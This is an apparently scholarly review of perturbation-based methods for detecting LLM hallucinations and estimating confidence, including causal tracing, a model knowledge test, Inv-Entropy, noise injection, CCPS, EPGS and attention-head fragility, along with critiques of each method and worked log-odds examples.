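When a question comes without a passage, the only thing left to disturb is the question. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this as part of causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then ran the model three times:

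1. A clean run, with the prompt unchanged.
2. A corrupted run, with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, here "The Space Needle".
3. A restored run, with the same noise but with selected internal activations copied back from the clean run.

The difference between the first two runs is the drop in the right answer's probability. Over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise cut that probability from an average of 27.0% to 8.47%.

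Restoring only the most influential activation at the last token of the subject's name raised the average to 19.5%, even though the name was still noisy. The drop therefore came largely from losing information about the subject, not from a general disruption of the model. Nobody has shown this for a stylistic sentence placed after an answer.

The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. With noise a third as strong, the average drop was very small. Liew and colleagues' assumption that well-learned facts withstand small random noise can therefore be right even though Meng and colleagues found that strong noise disrupts them.

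Causal tracing supports only half of the sensitivity reading, because the sample included only facts that the model got right. The other half requires evidence that the same noise leaves wrong answers mostly unchanged. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the model was unsure which instrument a person played and seemed to guess the piano mainly from the word "performing". Noise on the person's name might barely affect such a guess, even though the guess still depends on another word in the question.

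*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) added noise to the subject in questions that models had answered wrongly, and described two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model ignores the relation in the question and gives something closely associated with the subject, or occasionally the subject itself. For example, when asked where a footballer was born, a model might name the city he plays for. Noise on his name should make that answer less probable, as it would a correct one. In the second kind, the answer has little to do with the subject, which suggests that the model lacks general knowledge about it. The experiment can't show how often noise weakens wrong answers, because the researchers kept drawing noise until they had ten samples that shifted the balance between two candidate answers in the required direction.

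Researchers still use subject noise in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that it typically disrupts correct predictions in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their components, and measures how much subject noise reduces the difference between the raw scores of the true answer and a false alternative. A confidence score could use this measure, since raw scores don't bunch together as probabilities do near 0 and 1, but it would need a plausible alternative for every answer.

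### The model knowledge test

In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, first posted in 2024, Lee, Hsu and colleagues took up the missing comparison. They wanted to know whether subject noise affects invented text as much as text based on knowledge, and they distinguished three kinds:

- Aligned text is a correct answer about something the model knows, such as the habitat of the pika.
- Misaligned text contradicts what the model knows. The researchers produced it by telling the model to contradict a correct answer.
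- Fabricated text answers a question about something that doesn't exist, such as the habitat of the "Hornoda", which a model placed in the deserts of North Africa and the Middle East.

In a first experiment with Llama-2-13B, they took twelve texts of each kind and added noise to every occurrence of the name, in both question and answer, at the same relative strength that Meng and colleagues used. They recorded the change in each token's probability and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$, which measures how much the whole next-token distribution changed from the original $P$ to the noisy $P'$.

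| Text | Mean divergence | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.92 | −0.16 |
| Misaligned | 1.36 | +0.03 |
| Fabricated | 0.21 | −0.03 |

The right-hand column is some of the most direct evidence for the sensitivity reading. Correct answers lost 0.16 on average, fabricated answers lost almost nothing, and contradictory answers gained a little. In the middle column, which ignores the sign of the change, contradictory answers changed the most. A score that ignores direction, such as the divergence, would therefore rank them as the best-supported texts in the sample.

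The experiment is easier than a real test because it uses only thirty-six texts and its contradictions are unlike ordinary mistakes. One contradiction, in a related set of biographies, calls the film director Ram Gopal Varma an alien from the planet Zorgon. A model that has learned about the subject gives such a phrase a very low probability, which can hardly fall further and can easily rise when the name is scrambled. Errors that arise without an instruction to lie would be a harder test. Simhi and colleagues produced some with a prompt about two students sitting a difficult exam that they only need to pass. The model could answer the questions correctly but sometimes got them wrong in this setting. Before any scrambling, such errors may be much more probable than the claim about Zorgon.

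Lee and colleagues used the difference between fabricated and other text to build a detector, the model knowledge test. A language-processing program finds the names and noun phrases in the question. The test adds noise to each one, averages the divergence over the half of the answer's tokens that react most, and repeats this ten times with new noise. If the result is below a threshold, the test classifies the answer as fabricated. The table gives the percentage of each kind of text that the test flagged. "Concepts" are questions about real and invented things such as foods, animals and medicines. The invented people in "biographies" are names paired with the wrong job.

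| Model | Questions | Fabricated | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | concepts | 88.5 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | biographies | 86.2 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | concepts | 85.2 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | biographies | 97.7 | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-7B | concepts | 83.4 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Mistral-7B | biographies | 95.3 | 6.3 | 9.4 |

The test finds most fabrications but passes contradictions about as often as correct answers. It detects whether the model has information about the subject rather than whether the answer is right.

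A small reaction to noise reveals fabrications that methods based on agreement or probability mostly miss. With Llama-2 on the concepts, SelfCheckGPT caught only 17.6% of the fabricated answers, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model inventing the same thing repeatedly. Ranking by probability caught 21.4%, and none on the biographies. Fabricated biographies were evidently about as probable as faithful ones, so a low starting probability can't easily explain why noise affected fabrications so little.

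Part of the separation may come from the design, however. The test adds weaker noise to names that the model finds improbable. For a name of $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the strength is

$$w = a\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{k-1}\,\log p(t_k \mid t_{<k})\right)^{-1}$$

where $a$ depends on how much attention the model pays to the name. Take two names of three tokens with the same $a$. If the second and third tokens of a familiar name each have a log-probability of −1, then $w = 0.55a$. If those of an invented name have −6, then $w = 0.17a$. The invented name gets less than a third of the noise, so its answer should move less even if both answers depend on their subjects equally. The first experiment used equal noise and still found a large difference, so the effect doesn't come entirely from the weighting. A version of the full test with equal noise would show how much does.

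For answers that pass, a second stage treats a large fall in probability as a sign of a faithful answer and a large rise as a sign of a contradiction. It sends the rest to SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement between sampled answers. The second stage relies mostly on this check. In the standard setting for Llama-2 on the concepts, 284 of 322 answers went to SelfCheckGPT, and sending only 30 lowered overall accuracy from 83.7% to 77.1%.

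### Real subjects and ordinary mistakes

An invented animal is an extreme case of missing knowledge, but Lee and colleagues also tried the method on 318 TriviaQA questions, labelling answers by whether they matched the reference answers. In one of the errors the knowledge test caught, Llama-2 answered "Serena Williams" ten times out of ten when asked which tennis champion is the daughter of Melanie Molitor. Every other detector accepted this answer, but the divergence was only 0.037, far below the threshold of about 1.

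Such cases were rare. Most of the wrong answers in this set came from questions that the model usually got right, because Lee and colleagues included a wrong answer for each of those too. Only the remaining questions, which the model usually got wrong, clearly suggest missing knowledge. Their share can be calculated from the reported numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers from questions it mostly failed | Wrong answers flagged as fabricated |
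|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 19% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 1.3% |

Even if every flagged answer belonged to a question that the model mostly failed, the test would have missed about half of the answers to such questions with Llama-2 and nearly all of them with Qwen. The threshold was set using invented subjects, and a lower or higher one might suit trivia better. A model may also know something about a real subject without knowing the answer. If it knows that Molitor has to do with tennis but not whose mother she is, noise on the name would disturb a wrong guess as well. The two-stage method was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate than SelfCheckGPT on these questions.

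Some models already decline to answer questions about things that don't exist. Lee and colleagues left Qwen out of the tests with invented subjects because it produced too few fabrications. The more often models decline such questions, the more a detector's value depends on how well it works for real subjects that a model only partly knows. The evidence for this detector is weakest in those cases.

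The keyword experiments of Tong and colleagues suggest a similar difficulty. Their detector checks whether the model shifts towards the right answer when a misleading cue is removed. A model that lacks the knowledge has no right answer to shift towards, and removing keywords affects its correct and incorrect answers in ways that are harder to tell apart. A small change may still indicate that the model is guessing, but it can't show which guesses are right.

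Adding noise to the subject of the question could, however, help with answers that barely change when a passage is removed. If a model answers that Southern California touches the Pacific, removing the passage has little effect because the model learned this in training. Scrambling "Southern California" should have a large effect. Either change should have little effect on an invented sentence about a subject unfamiliar to the model. Running both tests might therefore distinguish learned facts from invented ones where the log-likelihood gap can't. Lee and colleagues didn't combine the tests. On HaluEval, whose questions come with passages, they skipped the knowledge test and used only the second stage.

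It is not obvious what either test should remove or change when a question requires a long calculation. Tong and colleagues note that an error in multi-step mathematics may come from many intermediate steps rather than one dominant keyword, so removing part of the question may not have the expected effect. Lee and colleagues leave arithmetic and reasoning to future work.

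## The opposite view, that confident answers are stable

On the view that confident answers are stable, a model that knows where the Java Trench is should give the same answer to "Which ocean is the Java Trench part of?" and "In which ocean does the Java Trench lie?" If rewording the question changes the answer, the model was probably unsure. This argument applies only to harmless changes like this one, not to deleting a passage or scrambling a name.

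### What the argument assumes

Part of the argument is that if two questions have the same correct answer and a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because a model can give the same wrong answer to every version of a question. Llama-2 named Serena Williams as Melanie Molitor's daughter ten times out of ten, and rewording the question might not have changed that.

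A confidence score based on stability also assumes that the change to the input is harmless, that a model that knows the answer will give it under any wording, and that a model that doesn't know will vary its answer. The second assumption can fail, as Simhi and colleagues showed when they changed only the instructions and got wrong answers to questions that the model could answer correctly. The third can fail too, since a model may guess the piano whenever it is asked what instrument an unfamiliar musician plays.

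Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, put the argument into mathematical form for a simplified case, in which a question is a list of numbers $x$ and its answer is a single number. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct answer and $\hat{f}(x)$ the model's answer. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$, but only in directions that leave the correct answer unchanged. For small $\sigma$, the variance of the model's answers is

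$$\text{Var}[\hat{f}(x')] \approx \sigma^2\,\|\nabla \hat{f}(x)\|^2 \sin^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat{f}$ and $f^*$, which point in the directions in which the model's answer and the correct answer increase fastest. If both answers depend on the same features of the question, the angle and the variance are zero.

Suppose $x_1$ is what a question asks, $x_2$ is how it is worded, and the correct answer is $x_1$. If a model outputs $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, its answer depends on the wording, and rewording gives a variance of $0.25\sigma^2$. A model that outputs $x_1 + 5$ is wrong by 5 every time, but its variance is zero. The formula detects dependence on wording but misses any error that stays the same across wordings.

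The example also shows why the change has to be harmless. If rewording accidentally shifts $x_1$ as well, by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, a perfect model that outputs $x_1$ has a variance of $\sigma^2$, four times that of the flawed model under harmless rewording. The perfect model therefore looks less certain, even though it is right to change its answer.

### Rewording the question

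In 2024, Gao and colleagues built SPUQ, an early method of this kind. As Song and colleagues describe it, SPUQ randomly changes both the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. It then combines the variation across the new answers into a measure of uncertainty.

Ordinary sampling repeats the same question, so it shows only how the model spreads its probability across answers to one wording. Suppose a model gives "Indian Ocean" a probability of 0.95 under one wording and 0.30 under another. There is about a 60% chance that ten answers to the first wording would all be "Indian Ocean", so repeated sampling would probably not reveal the problem, but rewording could. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied even when the wording stays the same, so if the temperature and wording change together, it is hard to tell which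 caused a disagreement.

Inv-Entropy also compares new answers, but it works backwards and measures how varied the inputs behind one output are. Song and colleagues chose this direction because very different prompts often produce similar answers, while a small change to a prompt usually changes the answer only slightly. The model answers each of several rewordings several times, and the method picks one answer per rewording at random. It then measures the similarity in meaning, $a$, between each pair of questions and each pair of answers, and converts the similarities between questions into probabilities:

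$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{a(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i, x_k)}$$

The answers get a matching table, $P_y$. Combining the two gives the probability of a question given an answer:

$$P(x_i \mid y_j) = \sum_k P_y[j,k]\,P_x[k,i]$$

This describes a walk in two steps. It starts at answer $j$, moves to a similar answer $k$, and then moves from the question behind $k$ to a similar question $i$. The score uses the probability that the walk ends at the question that produced the starting answer:

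$$H = -\sum_i P(x_i \mid y_i)\log P(x_i \mid y_i)$$

The method repeats this with other random picks and averages the results. A high score counts as a sign of uncertainty.

In a small example of how the score behaves, a question has six versions, and any two questions or answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't.

| Questions | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
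| All six mean the same | Any pattern | 1.79 |
| Two meanings, three questions each | All the same | 1.79 |
| Two meanings, three questions each | One answer for each meaning | 2.20 |
| Two meanings, three questions each | Two answers, each given to two questions of one meaning and one of the other | 1.83 |

If all the rewordings are perfect paraphrases, the score is the same whatever the model answers. It is highest when the answer changes with the meaning of the question, as a good model's answer should. The score barely rises when questions with the same meaning get different answers, although Song and colleagues interpret a high score partly as a sign of this inconsistency. Real similarities fall between 0 and 1, so the score may behave better in practice than in this simplified case. But it needs questions that differ in meaning, which makes it an odd fit for an argument about harmless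 changes.

This may help explain why the score benefits from more aggressive rewording. Song and colleagues designed a genetic algorithm that replaces a keyword with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term, or deletes it, and then cuts up and recombines the resulting sentences. They report that the algorithm significantly improves perturbation-based estimates. Such changes often alter what is being asked. For example, deleting "Java" from the question about the trench leaves no way to tell which ocean is correct. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reworded questions can drift in meaning, and they use the similarities to adjust each one's weight.

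In tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo with five question sets, the Inv-Entropy paper reports that its method outperforms existing methods based on meaning. One of these, semantic entropy, measures the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning. It was a fairly weak baseline, with an AUROC between 0.518 and 0.679 in these tests.

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, use a trained classifier to determine how much each kind of change matters. Two of their six procedures leave the prompt unchanged.

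| Procedure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic decoding | Generates five answers to the same prompt, using three ways of choosing tokens |
| Paraphrasing | Translates the text into French and back |
| Sentence permutation | Moves sentences that contain names to random places |
| Entity frequency amplification | Repeats a sentence that contains a name |
| Stopword removal | Deletes common words such as "the" and "to" |
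| Split response consistency | Splits one long answer in two and checks whether the parts contradict each other |

Each of the first five procedures yields several new answers. The method counts the different meanings among them and measures their average overlap in wording, which gives two features per procedure. For example, the answers "excellent", "great", "bad", "subpar" and "fantastic" have two meanings. The split answer adds one more feature. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns from labelled examples how to turn the features into a probability that the answer is correct. It can give each feature a positive or negative weight, so the method doesn't depend on the stability reading being right.

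In their illustration, a passage describes Normandy as a region of France, and the question is which country it is in. The model answers "France" when a sentence is repeated, but "Iceland" when the passage is paraphrased, "Denmark" when it is reordered and "Norway" when common words are removed. The paraphrase also lost a statement about the Normans merging with Carolingian cultures, which would matter if the question were about those cultures, but doesn't here. Deleting common words can be worse, because "a letter from Ann to Ben" becomes "letter Ann Ben", which doesn't show who wrote it. Pedapati and colleagues report that the four changes to the prompt kept its meaning in almost all cases.

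The classifier was tested on four question-answering sets with models including Mistral-7B and GPT-4, and on two summarisation sets with two smaller models. It beat the baselines by more than 10% in AUROC in some cases. A classifier trained on one model's answers also worked well for other models on the same question set. However, some of its lead over ordinary sampling may come from training on labels, and some of its features come from stochastic decoding, which is itself ordinary sampling. Comparing the full classifier with one trained only on the stochastic decoding features would be the cleanest way to measure what rewording adds.

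### Noise during sampling

Rewording always risks changing the question. Adding noise inside the model avoids this, because the words stay the same. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* gives a Bayesian reason for doing so. Many settings of a model's weights would fit its training text about equally well. If these plausible models agree on an answer, the training text probably settles the question, and if they disagree, it probably doesn't. Ideally, we would average over all of them:

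$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\,p(\omega \mid D)\,d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the training text, and $p(\omega \mid D)$ for how plausible the weights are given that text. Ordinary sampling uses a single setting of the weights, so it captures the randomness in that model's output (aleatoric uncertainty) but misses most of the doubt about which model is right (epistemic uncertainty).

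Nobody can compute $p(\omega \mid D)$ for a large language model, so the researchers use a simple substitute. They add random amounts between 0 and 0.07 to the feed-forward activations in the later layers, which has roughly the same effect as changing some of the weights. They draw new random amounts for each answer and keep them fixed for all its tokens, so each answer effectively comes from a slightly different model. The score is the entropy of ten final answers.

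The February 2025 preprint compares this with sampling ten answers without noise. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, before and after adding noise. CSQA is a set of commonsense questions.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4 → 57.1 | 59.0 → 61.7 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 → 72.5 | 75.1 → 76.6 | 82.0 → 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1 → 81.3 | 73.0 → 75.0 | 77.6 → 79.4 |
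| Llama-2-7B | 71.6 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 71.6 | 74.0 → 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 → 79.3 | 67.6 → 69.1 | 73.4 → 75.1 |

This is good evidence that perturbation adds something to ordinary sampling, because both versions use the same number of answers and neither uses a trained classifier. The average gain is 4.4 points on mathematics, 1.8 on commonsense questions and 1.1 on trivia. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, the entropy from noise alone and the entropy from sampling alone had a correlation of only 0.58, so they measure partly different things. The noise didn't reduce the model's accuracy, which was 24.1% with noise and 23.6% without. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 reports significant improvements across several measures of uncertainty.

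The Bayesian argument doesn't determine the size or shape of the noise. The researchers suggest choosing its size on a validation set. The noise is also never negative, so it can only raise activations, whereas plausible models would presumably lie on both sides of the trained one. The results show that this noise is useful, but not that it imitates the models that other training runs would have produced.

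The preprint's case study counts a question as hallucinated if most of its ten answers are wrong. The score therefore ranks questions and can't identify a single wrong answer among nine right ones. It could do well by finding the hard questions, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues.

### Pushing the final hidden state

Generating ten answers is slow. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, score the answer that the model has already given. For each of its tokens $t$, they take the final hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. They then push $h$ in the direction $d$ that lowers the probability of $t$ fastest:

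$$h_s = h + 4s\,d, \qquad d = \frac{\nabla_h[-\log p(t \mid h)]}{\|\nabla_h[-\log p(t \mid h)]\|}, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 5$$

The largest push has a length of 20, because the model's output tended to become gibberish beyond that. After each push they recompute the probabilities. They expect the hidden states behind confident answers to be more stable under the pushes. They train a small network on labelled answers to predict whether the whole answer is correct, using features such as the token's original probability, how much the probabilities changed, and how long a push had to be before another token became the most probable.

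They tested the method, called CCPS, on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using exam questions from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Compared with the best earlier method, it raised AUROC by 6 percentage points on average and cut expected calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by about 55%. However, the better calibration comes from the trained classifier, not from the perturbation alone.

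Unlike noise in earlier layers, these pushes affect only the last step of the computation. Their results depend entirely on $h$, the chosen token and the model's fixed output weights. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore learn the same things from the unperturbed $h$. The pushes can only put this information in a more convenient form, though they may do that well. CCPS beats the baselines on average, and these include SAPLMA, which trains a classifier on unperturbed hidden states. But CCPS also has its own network and an extra stage of training, which may account for part of the lead.

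Some of the stability that CCPS measures is just the starting probability in another form. If there are only two possible tokens, $t$ and $c$, and the output step is linear, the shortest push that makes them equally probable has length

$$\frac{\log p_t - \log p_c}{\|w_t - w_c\|}$$

where $w_t$ and $w_c$ are their output weights. With the same weights, a token that leads by 0.9 to 0.1 survives a push 5.4 times as long as one that leads by 0.6 to 0.4. This is the counterpart of the ceiling on probability drops, and it calls for the same control, a comparison of answers with similar starting probabilities.

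### Stubborn errors and sharp regions

Liew and colleagues expect noise to disrupt the gradient more for stubborn errors, which a model repeats with confidence, than for facts. The loss, $-\log p$ for the model's own answer, is low in both cases because the model gives both answers a high probability. They hypothesize that as the weights vary, this low-loss region is wide and flat for facts but narrow and steep for stubborn errors. Changing the weights slightly should then produce a much larger gradient for an error.

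Measuring the full shape of the valley is too expensive, so Liew and colleagues use noise in the question's embeddings as a substitute for changes to the weights. Their method, EPGS, keeps the answer fixed and picks out its main name, such as "Christopher Nolan". It computes the gradient of that name's loss with respect to the weights of the last layer, once without noise ($g$) and once with it ($\tilde{g}$). The score is

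$$S = \|g\|\left(1 - \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\|g\|\,\|\tilde{g}\|}\right)$$

The term in brackets is 0 if the noise leaves the gradient's direction unchanged and 1 if it rotates the gradient by 90 degrees. A high score counts as a sign of error.

The theory doesn't fit the score well. The proof assumes that the model is exactly at a minimum, where $g$ is zero, but then the score would be zero for every answer. In practice $g$ is small but not zero, and its size depends on the answer's probability.

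The most direct evidence comes from 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors on TriviaQA, all with an answer probability above 0.80. The steepest curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors, and its correlation with the score was 0.855. But curvature also depends on probability. In the simplest case, with two answers, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has size $1 - p$ and the curvature is $p(1 - p)$. The curvature is 0.038 at a probability of 0.96 and 0.098 at 0.89, about 2.5 times as large. A modest difference in starting probability could therefore produce the same result. Comparing facts and errors with equal probabilities would show whether curvature differs for any other reason.

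The noise is also much stronger than the idea of a local valley suggests. At the default setting, its overall size is about 8 times that of the embeddings in Llama-2, 14 times in Llama-3 and 47 times in Mistral, although Liew and colleagues call it a tiny amount in a lay summary. Meng and colleagues greatly weakened GPT-2 XL's recall of known facts with noise only three times as large as the spread of the embeddings, so the answers in this experiment are unlikely to have stayed stable. With so much noise, the score may measure how much the gradient depends on having a readable question.

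The comparisons between kinds of noise are also puzzling. Adding the prompt "Please answer this:" gave the same AUROC as the embedding noise to four decimal places in all six tests, which suggests a mistake in the table. Adding a blank space came within 0.03 of the embedding noise every time. Liew and colleagues report that performance changed by less than 2% across noise sizes, but the AUROC for Llama-2 on the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD varied from 0.692 to 0.798. Scoring answers by $\|g\|$ alone would show how much the noise contributes.

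EPGS did better than sampling on stubborn errors. On questions that a model answered consistently, EPGS beat semantic entropy (AUROC 0.58 to 0.71) in all six tests. Its lead over the best of six baselines was about 0.12 on SQuAD, but less than 0.03 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On full question sets, EPGS came first in all twelve tests when labels were based on similarity in meaning, but in only six of twelve when they were based on word overlap.

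EPGS also did better on popular misconceptions than the theory would suggest. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.66 to 0.70 on three models, though for two of them the best baseline was only about 0.01 behind. Rare facts may be a bigger problem. Liew and colleagues point out that a model may have to memorise them in the same brittle way as errors, so EPGS may flag true but obscure answers as errors.

### Confident but fragile answers

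Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, look for confident errors that depend on a few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, for example from a passage to the answer. Models can often lose many heads with little effect, because others carry the same information. If removing a few heads changes an answer, that answer may have less support than its probability suggests.

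Their method, ASMI, keeps the model's answer fixed and scores it 40 times. Each time, every head in one layer has a 15% chance of being switched off. At each token, the method computes the mutual information between the choice of heads and the prediction:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40} H(p_s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the next-token distribution in run $s$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over all runs, and $H$ is entropy. Suppose half the runs give "bedroom" a probability of 0.9 and "garden" 0.1, and the other half give the reverse. The mutual information is 0.37, because each run puts most of its probability on one word but the word differs between runs. It would be 0 if every run gave both words 0.5. The main version of the score also gives less weight to disagreement between similar words, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

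Kim and colleagues predicted that this would help when the answer comes from a supplied text but not when the model answers from memory, because stored facts lie mainly outside the attention heads. They tested the prediction on three question sets with supplied text, including BabiQA, a set of simple artificial stories, and on TriviaQA without documents. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as the least confident ones are removed. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

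| Model | Method | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Answer probability | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | ASMI | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer probability | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | ASMI | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
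| Llama-2-7B | Answer probability | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | ASMI | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer probability | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | ASMI | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

ASMI does about as well as semantic entropy on most of the datasets with supplied text, although it needs one answer instead of ten extra samples. Its large lead over the answer probability on SQuAD with Llama-2 is weaker evidence than it seems, because 28.5% of that model's answers were blank, which distorts scores that depend on length. On TriviaQA it never beats the answer probability, as predicted.

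The method does not always take less total time than sampling. With Qwen3-4B, it took 27% less time than semantic entropy on CoQA, where the inputs are long, but 15% more on SQuAD.

The advantage is clearest among answers with a high initial probability. On BabiQA, 31% of the confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the confident and robust ones. Kim and colleagues took the more probable half of the answers and discarded the more fragile half of those. The error rate fell from 16.0% to 5.6% on BabiQA and from 13.6% to 7.2% on CoQA. Discarding the same number by entropy left error rates of 9.2% and 10.8%. On TriviaQA, entropy did slightly better than fragility.

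They also tested whether fragility adds information beyond the answer's probability and entropy combined. On the sets with supplied text, adding fragility raised the AUROC of a simple classifier by 0.004 to 0.020 in the main analysis. On TriviaQA, it made almost no difference. Fragility therefore adds some information, but very little when averaged over all answers. It is more useful to someone who acts only on highly probable answers.

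Another experiment removed the passages from the SQuAD questions, so that only the source of the answers changed. ASMI then scored 0.054 below the answer probability, compared with 0.034 below with the passages. This contrast adds little support to Kim and colleagues' prediction, because the 95% intervals for the two gaps overlap heavily (−0.088 to −0.021 without passages and −0.078 to 0.010 with them). Kim and colleagues treat the gap with passages as a tie because its interval includes zero.

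Fragility is common when models answer from memory, though it is of little use there as a measure of confidence. Switching off the eight most important heads changed 63% of the most fragile tokens on TriviaQA, more than on any dataset that supplied text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heads retrieve a stored fact in much the same way however well the model knows it, so disturbing them reveals little about how well it knows the fact.

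Llama-2 had the opposite problem on BabiQA, where switching off heads hardly affected its predictions. The average mutual information was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, so the model was stable even when it was wrong. Its answer probability still separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. A very small reaction across a whole question set may therefore mean that the perturbation is too weak to reveal anything, and a user could notice such a reaction without labels. Kim and colleagues propose this as a check, but it rests on a single case that they examined after seeing the result.

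## When sensitivity indicates support and when it indicates doubt

The best evidence that sensitivity indicates support comes from experiments that delete a passage or scramble a name. Much of the evidence that it indicates doubt comes from changes that leave the question answerable, such as paraphrases. Both interpretations could therefore be right, each for its own kind of perturbation. A small calculation shows how changing the perturbation can reverse the ranking of the same two answers.

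### An illustration with log-odds

Suppose that the log-odds of an answer are the sum of two numbers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + e$$

Here $e$ is what the evidence contributes, and $b$, the prior, covers everything else that makes the answer more or less probable. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a similar sum to describe how strongly a language model believes in a concept, such as a personality it should adopt. The numbers below are invented, and real models may not follow such a simple rule.

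Removing the evidence subtracts $e$ from the log-odds. A harmless change, such as a paraphrase, leaves $e$ in place but may still shift the log-odds slightly in either direction. If this shift has size $s$, the probability moves by about $p(1-p)s$, because $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. The curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

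| Answer | Probability | $e$ | Probability without the evidence | Fall | Movement under jitter of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.95 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Unsupported guess | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Confident error | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| True, known by heart | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Subtracting 4 from the supported answer's starting log-odds of 2.94 leaves −1.06, a probability of 0.26. The supported answer falls ten times as far as the unsupported guess, so here a large change indicates support. Under jitter, the guess moves about five times as far as the supported answer, so a large change indicates doubt.

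The jitter column depends only on the starting probability, because jitter of 0.5 shifts the log-odds of all four answers equally. If jitter were always the same size for every answer, a stability score would add no information to the answer's probability. The score helps only if harmless changes cause less jitter in the answers that a model knows. Kim and colleagues found that fragility added very little to probability and entropy on average, so this difference in jitter may be small in practice.

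Stability also doesn't distinguish acceptance from rejection. A probability of 0.05 moves exactly as little as one of 0.95, so a steady probability of "True" can mean that the model firmly rejects the answer.

The confident error gets its probability from the prior. Jitter can't separate it from the supported answer, since both start at 0.95 and move by 0.02. Removing the evidence separates them easily, which is the strongest case for the sensitivity reading. But a true answer the model has memorized has the same numbers in its row as the confident error, so using ratios or log-odds instead of differences can't distinguish them.

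The same answer can have a different $e$ under a different perturbation, because the prior includes whatever the perturbation leaves unchanged. For example, $e$ can be small when someone deletes the passage but large when someone scrambles the name in the question.

### Noise that does both

Real noise probably obscures some of the evidence and also adds random variation. The next table shows the average absolute change in probability for the supported answer and the unsupported guess after removing part of the evidence and then raising or lowering the log-odds by 0.5 with equal chance.

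| Share of the evidence removed | Supported answer | Unsupported guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The order reverses when the noise removes a little more than 30% of the evidence. Anyone who doesn't know how much evidence the noise obscures therefore can't tell whether sensitivity indicates support or doubt. The exact crossing point is an artifact of the invented figures, but the general pattern fits Meng and colleagues' finding that noise on a subject's name had little effect until it was strong.

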